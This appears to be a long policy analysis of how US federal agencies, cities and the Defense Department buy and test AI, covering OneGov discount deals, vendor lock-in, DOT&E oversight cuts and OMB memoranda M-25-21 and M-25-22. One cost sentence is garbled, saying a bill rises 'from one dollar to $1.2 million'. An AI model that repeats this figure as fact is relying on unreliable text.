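Under OpenAI's new agreement, which took effect on October 1, 2026, agencies pay half price for the tokens they use, with no minimum order. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, then agreed to a 40% discount on usage (FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026)).

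The new agreements also cover tools for software developers. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) lists the API among the discounted products, and OpenAI includes its models and its coding tool, Codex. This could make it harder for agencies to leave after the second period than after the first. An agency that used only the chatbot could leave by retraining its staff, but one that builds a model into its own systems would also have to rewrite and retest software.

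Even with a discount, the increase can be steep. If an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $20 worth of tokens a month at full price, a 50% discount would take its annual bill from one dollar to $1.2 million. The actual cost is hard to predict. FedScoop cites the analyst firm Gartner, which faults vendors for not making clear how they count and bill tokens, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, who warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. If the full price rises, the discounted price rises with it, unless the agreement also fixes the full price.

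GSA says its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion and widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which is a saving of about $400 per employee. It does not explain how it calculated the savings. If it compared the promotional prices with full prices, the total includes money that many agencies would never have spent. The employee count may also include people who have access but don't use the tools.

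Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had warned in March that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her paper and a later talk. She expected little technical lock-in to a single product but a lot of dependence through habit, because people dislike moving their projects and changing their routines. She also pointed out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation contains a warning to officials about vendors that price a first sale below cost. Klemperer describes the same pattern of low initial prices followed by high ones.

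The renewals only partly support her claim. Agencies lost the nominal price but got large discounts for more than two years without committing to any spending. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to offer these discounts because Google, xAI and the AI search company Perplexity were still charging under 50 cents per agency.

GSA could use that price gap to measure how dependent agencies are on ChatGPT. Until February 2027, an agency can pay for every token it uses in ChatGPT or use Gemini for $0.47. GSA could count how many agencies switch, and compare those whose staff had used ChatGPT heavily with those whose staff had used it less. Some will stay because they think ChatGPT is better or because it already has their security approval, so GSA would have to separate those reasons from habit, as Greenstein tried to do for mainframes.

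The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how a trial can make a vendor the incumbent. HHS gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025. In October 2026, with the $1 price about to end, it planned a sole-source award to Anthropic, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (FedScoop, 2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* that the aim was to keep Claude running. A week later, GSA announced the 40% discount, which HHS can also use. By the time HHS holds its broader competition, its staff will have had at least ten months to get used to Claude, and a rival will have to be good enough to justify retraining them.

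### The case for cheap trials

Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Her argument is strong when an ordinary contract can take two years. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, two early search engines that Google overtook. A trial with no minimum term lets an agency find out what its staff need while the market is still changing.

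Other officials made similar points at a conference in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office said OneGov had helped the agency "really prove value". Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's AI adviser, defended taking "an educated risk that we can walk back". GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts, which suggests the trials strengthened at least some buyers' bargaining position.

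Cheap official tools may also be safer than unapproved ones. A Thomson Reuters study found that 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved. An agency can at least set rules for a chatbot it supplies.

The argument works only if agencies learn from their trials. GSA advises them to start with a small group of users and measure the results, but a flat price per agency gives them no financial reason to start small. An agency that wants to give all its staff the chatbot could still learn a lot by giving offices access in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting.

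Someone also has to write down the results. VA staff recorded no lessons from the survey-reading software they retired in 2023, even though VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

### USAi, the government's shared platform

An agency that orders ChatGPT gets one company's product and interface. On USAi, GSA's platform for several companies' chatbots, staff can keep using the same interface when GSA adds or removes models, so they should need less retraining.

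USAi also lets agencies share the work of testing. GSA told GAO that it repeatedly runs a set of tests on leading models, partly to see whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. GSA planned to test reliability before awarding multi-year contracts, and its terms limit vendors' access to what employees type. A small agency could hardly do all this alone, though it would still need to check how a model performs on the agency's own work.

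USAi was free to federal agencies until September 2026. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had begun charging a platform fee and passing on usage costs. GSA prefers usage charges to per-employee licences because it expects most people to use the chatbots lightly. It has less reason than a private vendor to exploit its customers' dependence, but an agency that built its routines around the free service still has to budget for the new charges.

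A central platform also makes it easy to remove a vendor. On February 27, 2026, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA announced that it was removing the company from USAi and the schedule. It reversed the decision after a court order on March 26, according to GSA (2026). Staff who used Claude through USAi could switch to another model on the same platform, but an agency that had taken only the $1 Claude offer had no ready substitute.

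### AI that arrives on an existing contract

OneGov was unusually public. The 13 purchases in GAO's April 2026 review were more ordinary, and most predated the OneGov offers. DOD and the Department of Homeland Security each made four, VA made three and GSA made two, under contracts dating from September 2018 to February 2025.

GAO picked the 13 cases for variety, including different kinds of AI, types of contract and effects on the public. The sample therefore shows how problems arise but not how common they are. GAO found the civilian cases through news reports and agencies' public lists of AI uses, and the military ones partly through a classified list of more than 200 activities.

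Sometimes the vendor introduced the AI, as with the chatbot in GSA's building-maintenance software. VA ordered medical software with AI features from a GSA schedule. GAO sees an advantage in this route because agencies receive new features quickly. But if the contract has no terms about AI, an agency may face unexpected costs or have no remedy when a model becomes less reliable.

A chatbot about building maintenance can do only limited harm, but a vendor could also add a feature to software that handles benefits or medical records, where the lack of a purchasing decision would matter much more. An agency normally writes requirements and compares products before it buys. When a vendor adds a feature to software already in use, nobody has to do either, so the agency needs some other occasion to ask whether the feature works.

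FEMA asked for AI when it bought its disaster-planning tool, but it used an existing contract that gave it no way to make the vendor run later tests. FEMA could have tested the tool itself, for instance by having experienced planners grade drafts without knowing which ones the software had written. That would have taken staff time, and officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they were short of technical experts. GAO does not say why FEMA later retired the tool, so the case does not show whether better testing would have kept it in use or ended its use sooner.

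### A licence fee for every vehicle

The Army came across the opposite of a $1 offer when it looked for AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, its planned infantry combat vehicle. Officials told GAO about a proposal with a licence fee of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, it would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. Dividing the total by the fee gives the approximate size of the fleet:

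$500 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 1,700 vehicles.

The Army rejected the proposal and began looking for cheaper kinds of licence. It could refuse fairly easily, because it was still developing the vehicle and crews did not yet rely on the software. If it had equipped the fleet before negotiating, refusing could have meant removing the targeting system from vehicles in service.

The price of a pilot can mislead. At the proposed fee, a trial on ten vehicles would cost $3 million a year, which a program office might well find reasonable, but keeping the software on 1,700 vehicles for twenty years would cost about $10 billion. The vendor's costs probably would not rise nearly as fast, since it can copy the same software to each vehicle. An office planning a trial could therefore ask for the full fleet price at the start, while it can still choose another vendor.

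Licences are only part of the cost. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, said buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing systems needed to keep it running.

### How seven cities buy AI

City governments depend on vendors even more than federal agencies do. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most interviewees worked in technology or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not develop their own AI.

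The researchers found participants through personal contacts, because many city employees needed permission to take part and were wary of strangers. The sample leans towards large cities and includes no vendors or residents. It is better evidence of how purchases happen than of how often each kind occurs. The employees described several routes:

| Route | How the city gets the AI | What it can bypass |
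|---|---|---|
| Full competition | The city requests proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract | Nothing in the usual process |
| Purchase below a cost threshold | An employee pays with a city purchasing card | Competition, negotiation and often any central review |
| Free tool | An employee signs up online | The whole purchasing process |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides the tool | Competition and, in some cities, review |
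| Piggyback contract | The city adopts a contract that another government signed | Competition and often any change of terms |
| Added feature | A vendor puts AI into software the city already uses | A new purchasing decision |

Employees can buy at their own discretion below a cost threshold, which varies by city. One procurement director said that thresholds "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the most dangerous. This is a sensible way to protect a budget, since officials cannot hold a competition for every small purchase, but it works badly for AI because a tool's price has little to do with the harm it can do.

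One city IT leader recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential city business, and its vendor could have used the recordings to improve its models. Because the tool was free, it never went to the people who check for such risks. Departments in the same city could also spend up to tens of thousands of dollars with little central oversight. Another city ran a generative AI pilot for $5.

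A donated AI system can affect residents as much as one the city paid for, and cities can review both donations and purchases that fall below a spending threshold. One large city sends anything involving a vendor through a central review and requires a contract even for a gift. By contrast, Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier case in which Palantir donated predictive policing technology to New Orleans.

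Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside formal competitions. This is plausible, especially now that so many tools are free, but 19 interviews cannot establish it. Some cities also could not give a count because their technology staff did not know what other departments were using.

A full competition did not guarantee good scrutiny. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could try a system, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

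### Shared forms and separate reviews

Some cities have since tried to make up for their lack of expertise by working together. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, publishes an AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors report what data they used to train a system, how they tested it and how well it performed. The coalition also publishes a Vendor Agreement, a set of clauses that cities can attach to a contract. Among other things, the clauses require the vendor to plan for AI failures, fix them and let the city monitor performance. Most of the cities in the study planned to use only the parts of these documents that mattered most to them.

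With these forms, cities don't have to write their own questions, but the forms don't work for every purchasing route. An employee who signs up for a free tool accepts the vendor's terms, and a city that adopts another government's contract often does not renegotiate it. Many vendors also refused to fill in the FactSheet or answer similar questions, saying the information was proprietary. When vendors did answer, staff could not always interpret the answers. One privacy specialist said her department asked for a standard measure of a model's accuracy but had no idea what counted as a good score.

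The 2026 OneGov agreements may give a city that orders through them better protection than the standard terms an employee accepts online. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer their federal discounts to state, local and tribal governments, and GSA says the OpenAI agreement includes its own AI conditions to protect government data. However, neither agreement has a minimum order, so a department could easily stay below its city's cost threshold and avoid local review.

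Three of the seven cities set up an AI review separate from the formal purchasing process. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and trained staff assess its risks, whatever its price. For riskier systems, some cities then require rules for use, public reporting or regular monitoring. The review can cover free and donated tools, but only if employees know about it and report what they want to use. One city built the review into an online purchasing system that its staff had used for years, so it was fairly confident of catching new AI systems.

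Features that vendors add later are harder to catch. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others relied on their office software and struggled to switch off its AI features. A city could ask vendors to give notice of new AI features and leave them off until it agrees, but it would probably have to get that promise before it depended on the product.

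Reviewers also need the authority to reject purchases. One city's policy required purchases to pass its AI review, and its technology director rejected one after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere often lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

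## The law on operational testing of US military systems

US law requires independent testing of some military systems before DOD buys them in quantity. Whether a system must be tested depends mainly on its cost and the acquisition pathway its managers chose. The harm its errors could do matters mostly when an official decides to consider it. This weakness is similar to one in city governments, which often review expensive AI tools and overlook cheap or free ones.

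### The bar on full production

Before the 1980s, the military gave troops weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and some failed in combat, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which later reported on the IVAS headset's failings. The main law on the office's work, section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from 1989.

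A military service usually buys a small first batch of a new weapon, called low-rate initial production, before committing to the full quantity. Under Section 4171, a major weapon program may not go beyond this batch until it has completed initial operational testing. The test must take place in the field, and computer simulation alone does not count. Before testing starts, the director must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding. The vendor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat.

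The director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the defense secretary, who may add comments but not change the text. DOD cannot make its final decision on full production until the congressional committees have the report.

A system does not have to pass operational testing before DOD buys it. DOD can legally buy large numbers of a weapon that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has called ineffective, as long as Congress has been told. DOD can also start using a system before the final production decision, but the director must then report as soon as practicable.

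The law suits tanks better than software. Tank production takes years to build up, which leaves time for a test, but an office can go from 100 software users to 50,000 by opening accounts. Section 4171 also requires only an initial test, even if a vendor later replaces the model inside the software.

A program counts as major mainly because of its cost. In 2020, DOD's policy set the threshold at $525 million for research and development or about $3.1 billion for procurement. DOT&E's *Legislation* lists a statute that allows increases in these thresholds. A targeting tool that cost $100 million to develop would fall well below the 2020 threshold for research and development, however serious its mistakes could be.

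Congress kept the bar on production when it passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The bar was still in the September 2026 release of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171* reproduces.

### The oversight list

The director can extend independent oversight to smaller programs. Section 139 of the U.S. Code allows the director to designate any DOD acquisition program as "major" for testing purposes. The director keeps these programs on an oversight list, together with those that qualify by size. Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) gives three grounds for listing a program:

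- it exceeds, or could exceed, the cost threshold for a major program,
- Congress or DOD has a high level of interest in it, or
- it provides a critical warfighting capability or a militarily significant change to an existing system.

The third ground is close to a risk test. It could cover a cheap AI tool that helps choose targets, but only if the director decides to list the tool.

The director approves the test plans of listed programs and reports on those programs independently. DOD policy also requires operational testing of other systems, but the service that wants the system runs those tests through its own test agency and does not need the director to approve the plans. The agency answers to the head of the service, so it is independent of the program's managers but not of the service.

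In the year covered by DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office published 28 evaluations of individual systems. In ten, it could not fully judge performance because early testing and early fielding had produced too little data. It judged the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the drop could easily be due to chance.

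The report also rates testing as adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The reasons for the shortfalls include two problems that can affect even programs on the list: a lack of operational testing before early fielding, and tests of versions that differed from those the troops received.

Maven has no entry among the report's department-wide or Army programs, although the IVAS headset and an Army pay system each have one. Maven may still be on the oversight list, because a listed program does not necessarily get an entry every year. According to DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), the list is on a page that requires a government access card, so the public cannot check whether Maven is on it.

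### What each pathway requires

The test duties on the main routes are as follows. They come mostly from DOD's 2024 instruction, and officials can adjust them to the program:

| Route | Test that remains | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Full initial operational test | The director approves the plan and reports to Congress | Before full production |
| Software | An operational assessment or a full initial operational test | The service's test agency; the director must agree for listed programs | In support of each operational release |
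| Middle tier | An evaluation tailored to the program's aims | The program's test team; the director approves the plan for listed programs | Plan before entry; results before the program moves on, within five years |
| Urgent | A short performance assessment, then another after deployment | The decision authority; the director approves the plan for listed programs | Before deployment, and before DOD decides the system's future |
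| Prototype OTA outside any pathway | Whatever the agreement requires | The office and the vendor, unless the director lists the project | No fixed point |

Congress provided for the software pathway in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. By law, DOD does not treat a program on this pathway as a major defense program, even if its cost exceeds the threshold. The production bar therefore does not apply automatically, though the director can still put the program on the oversight list.

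DOD's instruction fills part of the gap. A program on the pathway must deliver a first useful version within a year of committing funds, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. For each operational release, the service's test agency chooses between a limited assessment and a full test, depending on how critical the new functions are. The agency's staff should also observe the developers' tests, including tests of versions that won't be fielded, but only "as resources allow".

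This may suit AI better than the statutory test. A language model can change several times a year, so the results of one large test are soon outdated. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared DOD's test policies with the practices of leading companies, such as testing in repeated cycles and getting regular feedback from users. The policies for the software and urgent pathways reflected these practices more than the policies for the major and middle-tier pathways, where DOD spends most of its weapons money.

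GAO also says that testing is not the main cause of delay. Tests often show that a program's plans were unrealistic from the start, and the program then needs time to fix the problems. Programs that leave the major pathway are not necessarily tested less well, but software programs depend more on their test agency having enough skilled people.

A program must have its test strategy and plans ready before it formally enters the middle-tier pathway. Testers then evaluate the system in time for the decision on next steps, which may include initial production.

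The director oversees few middle-tier efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand this oversight. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid testing requirements, but GAO does not identify a program that chose the pathway for this reason.

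The gap matters more as use of the pathway grows. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that DOD had increased its use of the middle tier and that some programs had entered it with immature technology. Such programs are the most likely both to have faults that a realistic test would reveal and to run short of time for one.

On the urgent pathway, a short test plan can replace the usual master plan. According to DAU's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a plan for the performance assessment required before deployment is generally enough, even for a program under the director's oversight. The program must also collect users' feedback, plan how to correct faults and schedule a second assessment after deployment.

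The second assessment is a sensible compromise because troops get something useful quickly and DOD reassesses the system before deciding whether to keep it. This works only if someone is willing to withdraw a system that units have come to rely on.

**Prototypes under other transaction agreements (OTAs).** If an office uses an OTA for a program on the software pathway, the pathway's rules still apply. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can oversee a system bought entirely through OTAs, as happened with the IVAS headset.

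A prototype project that belongs to no pathway may never be independently tested, because the law on follow-on production does not require it. The director can list "similar prototyping and fielding activities", but only if the director knows that a project exists and considers it important enough.

**Services.** AI that DOD rents could also fall under the rules for buying services. These rules require operational testing only if the service will affect how well troops can fight. In that case, the test strategy concentrates on cyber security and on working with other systems, so a model could do well on both and still give wrong answers.

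### One targeting tool bought in three ways

Suppose the Army wants software that studies sensor data and suggests targets, which a human operator must approve. The product, the vendor and the risk of a wrong suggestion are the same in each case below, and the software costs enough to count as a major weapon program. The dates are invented, but the order of events follows the rules:

| Month | Major program | Software pathway | Prototype OTA outside any pathway |
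|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Development starts | Development starts, with testers involved in planning | The Army signs the agreement |
| 6 | Developer's tests | A few users try an early version | One command tries the software |
| 12 | Developer's tests | **First mandatory independent test**, then the first operational release | The Army declares the prototype a success |
| 15 | Developer's tests | Work on the next release | Follow-on production award |
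| 24 | Two commands receive the software as the "first batch" | Second operational release, with its own testing | Every command uses the software |
| 36 | **First mandatory independent test** | Third operational release, with its own testing | **Still no mandatory independent test** |
| 42 | The director reports to Congress, and the Army can approve full use | Work on the next release | Every command uses the software |

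The software pathway has the earliest independent test, two years before the major program's. But the Army's test agency could choose a limited assessment, and the director would report to Congress only if the program was on the oversight list. The major program's test is late but the most thorough, and only two commands have the software by then.

On the prototype route, every command could be using the software before anyone outside the program had to test it. An office could prevent this by writing the agreement so that the Army's test agency must evaluate the software and the production award depends on the result. It would have to add these terms before signing, while several vendors were still competing.

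A system can also move from one route to another. If the Army moved the prototype into the software pathway in month 24, testers would have to examine the next operational release. Commanders would already be using the software every day by then, so a bad result would be much harder to act on. Making the software a program of record would not by itself set a test date, because the pathway determines the date. DOD's decision to make Maven a program of record therefore does not settle when it must undergo an independent test. The timing matters because Maven's early contracts lacked clear performance measures.

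### The review of autonomous weapons

DOD Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems and applies according to what a weapon does, regardless of its cost. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

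The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A small prototype goes through the same review as a program worth billions. Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must be satisfied that realistic testing has shown that it works as intended and lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

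The directive exempts some weapons from the review, including certain operator-supervised defenses that protect a base or ship from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The reviewers are senior officials, not testers, so they rely on evidence that others have gathered.

The most important limit for AI is the definition, which depends on who makes the final choice. The hypothetical Army targeting tool would probably need no senior review, because an operator approves each target. The same applies to the Maven Smart System as DOD describes it. Yet an operator who has a few seconds to judge each suggestion may add little protection. A rule based on how much an operator can realistically check would cover more of the risk, but it would be harder to apply.

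DOD still counted the directive among its governing policies in September 2025, when it issued its *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) on testing autonomous systems. It also cites the directive as an authority for its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which gives procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. The duty to hold those tests comes from the general instruction, not the manual.

The directive is department policy, not a statute, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. But the authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires DOD to tell the congressional defense committees about changes to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

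### The 2025 cuts to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found duplicated roles and work that no statute required, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year and speed up deliveries.

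According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the number of authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Other accounts put the starting figure at 94 employees or 126 posts, probably because they count different groups, but they agree on the cut to 30.

The oversight list shrank at the same time, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The drop of about a third overstates the loss of oversight, because some programs had finished testing or been cancelled, and DOT&E had merged others into single entries. But DOT&E also removed programs because it decided they no longer needed oversight. GAO's figures do not break down the removals by reason.

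Even with the shorter list, each person has more to do. The number of listed programs per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to almost four afterwards. Staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

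These views come from people whose office lost more than half its posts, so some pessimism is natural. However, GAO similarly concluded that the reductions limit how deeply and widely DOT&E can oversee testing. Neither GAO nor Military Times identifies a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. Such a case may not become visible for years, if ever.

In November 2025, Hegseth announced wider reforms. According to GAO, one of his memos directs DOD to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. He said in a speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The idea is that waiting years for a new weapon endangers troops more than receiving an imperfect one. This is plausible for a drone that replaces nothing, but less convincing for targeting software, whose errors can create new dangers.

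A memo cannot repeal section 4171, so the reforms mostly affect duties that come from DOD policy. These include the testing requirements for the software, middle-tier and urgent pathways, which AI programs are most likely to use. DOT&E says it will overhaul its policies and combine developers' tests with operational ones. As of June 2026, the December 2024 instruction was still the most recent one on operational testing in DAU's list of policies.

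### Evidence on AI programs

Nobody has published a count of AI programs that left the oversight list or lost a planned test. Military Times reports that DOT&E eliminated its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, where work on AI would naturally fit. This is the clearest sign of reduced attention to AI, but DOT&E also created new units for cyber and space and may have moved some of the expertise there.

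DOT&E still works on AI. In fiscal 2025 it completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. It also sent Senate appropriators two reports on the Joint Fires Network, the battle management platform that DOD funds alongside Maven. Congress can therefore get information about a particular system by asking for it, even if no general rule requires a test.

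Congress asked DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but DOT&E had not done so by May. GAO suggests that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs. Even with that requirement, oversight of software programs and prototypes outside the pathways would still depend on the director's choice.

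The results have also become harder for the public to find. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. DOD said it did this to strengthen operational security, although the law requires an unclassified version of the reports. POGO found the files still online at their old addresses in mid-August and published its own links to them. People can still search these reports to see whether DOD has tested a particular AI system, but a system that was never on the oversight list will probably not be in them.

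## Civilian rules on pilots, high-impact uses and systems already bought

The main safety rules for civilian agencies depend on what an AI system is used for, so a free chatbot and a $50 million system can fall under the same rules if agencies use them for the same decisions. On April 3, 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, known as M-25-22, covers how they buy it. M-25-21 excuses most pilots from the safety rules, and many agencies first use AI in a pilot.

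### The meaning of "high-impact"

M-25-21 calls AI high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy,
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs,
- access to critical government resources or services,
- human health and safety,
- critical infrastructure or public safety, or
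- strategic assets, including sensitive and classified information.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting fraud in government services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

Most disagreements concern the words "a principal basis". OMB says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but also accepts that a tool can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. M-25-22 paraphrases the definition as "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so an official who relied on the paraphrase would exempt more tools.

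In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them can strongly influence who gets the job without being covered by the safety rules.

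OPM's reasoning holds only if the review is independent. Agencies could test this by hiding the AI's recommendation from reviewers for a random share of applicants and comparing the decisions. If reviewers chose very different people when they saw the recommendation, it would be hard to argue that the AI was not a principal basis for their decisions.

### Minimum practices, waivers and pilots

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven practices:

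1. Test the AI before deployment in ways that reflect the results expected in real use.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which covers the AI's purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the AI for falling performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
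5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a vendor won't let agency staff inspect a model, the staff must still test it another way, for instance by sending it queries and studying the answers. OMB sets no minimum score, so each agency decides what counts as good enough.

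These duties apply to existing AI as well as new purchases. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or "safely discontinue" the use.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, where the law allows.

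A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices under four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can choose whether to take part, with enough notice to decide.
- The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

Some exemption makes sense, because an agency often cannot tell how a tool performs in real use without trying it. But OMB does not limit how long a pilot can last or how many people it can involve, so a one-year trial in several states could arguably qualify. A pilot is also easier to justify than a waiver. The chief AI officer has to certify the pilot, but M-25-21 does not require a written risk assessment, annual renewal or a published explanation.

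### Contract terms against lock-in

M-25-22 lists four main protections against lock-in: portability, knowledge transfer, clear licensing terms and transparent pricing. Portability means the agency can move its data and models to another vendor without expensive conversion. Knowledge transfer means the vendor passes on what others need to know to run the system. OMB also suggests securing rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract.

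Some of the provisions are mandatory and others are only advice:

| Subject | What agencies must do | What OMB recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Address it in the contract, where applicable | Ask for the protections when inviting bids |
| Tests before award | Test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" | Seek demonstrations in realistic conditions |
| Tests after award | Secure the right to evaluate the system regularly, and use the agency's own data in independent evaluations | Require new versions to meet a performance standard, or restore the old version if they fail |
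| New AI features | No specific duty | Consider requiring the vendor to give notice |
| Leaving | No specific duty | Set criteria for retiring the system, and arrange the transfer of data once the agency decides not to extend |

The mandatory terms require an agency to address lock-in, but the exact protections "can vary". A contract that lets the agency export its data might comply even if switching vendors would mean rebuilding everything that uses the data, as the NHS would have to do if it left Foundry. GAO summarises the rules more weakly than OMB wrote them, saying that agencies "should" include lock-in terms and are "encouraged" to run tests before award. If federal auditors read the duties this way, busy contracting officers may too.

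OMB's advice on pricing also conflicts with how the government now buys. In a footnote, OMB suggested favouring vendors that avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts, because these encourage agencies to concentrate their spending on one company. Three months later, according to GAO, OMB told agencies to consolidate their purchasing through GSA. Both policies can save money, but consolidated purchasing relies on the volume discounts that the footnote discourages.

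### What the rules leave out

Neither memorandum covers AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for commanding troops and systems built into weapons. The Maven Smart System almost certainly falls in this category. The memoranda can still cover DOD's ordinary office software, although DOD does not have to list its individual AI uses.

**Common commercial products.** M-25-22 does not cover AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as the spelling checker in a word processor. The product must be widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI, so a chatbot would not qualify. M-25-21 has no such exclusion in its statement of scope. An agency that used an AI feature of its office software to screen benefit claims might therefore have to test it without any of the recommended contract terms.

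**Older contracts.** M-25-22 applies to contracts for which the agency invited bids on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. If the agency invited bids earlier, the contract is exempt, even if signed after that date, until the agency exercises an option to renew or extend it. OMB does not explain how the start date affects a new order on an old contract. FEMA used such an order for its disaster-planning tool, which left it unable to require later tests.

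M-25-22 also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally in its work. Both memoranda exclude basic and applied research unless its purpose is to develop an AI application for agency use.

### A benefits-screening pilot that becomes permanent

Suppose an agency buys software that reads disability claims and recommends which ones to reject. Deciding on benefits is on OMB's list, and the agency accepts that the tool is high-impact. It tries the software in three of its 50 offices for a year, then extends it to all of them. The dates below are invented, but the duties follow the memoranda:

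| Date | Event | Duties that begin | What the agency has committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The agency invites bids | Judge whether the use is likely to be high-impact | Staff time |
| January 2026 | It signs a one-year contract with an option for four more years | Test proposals as far as practicable before signing; secure testing rights and, where applicable, lock-in terms | One year's price |
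| February 2026 | The pilot begins | Meet the four pilot conditions; obtain security approval before use | Data connections and staff training |
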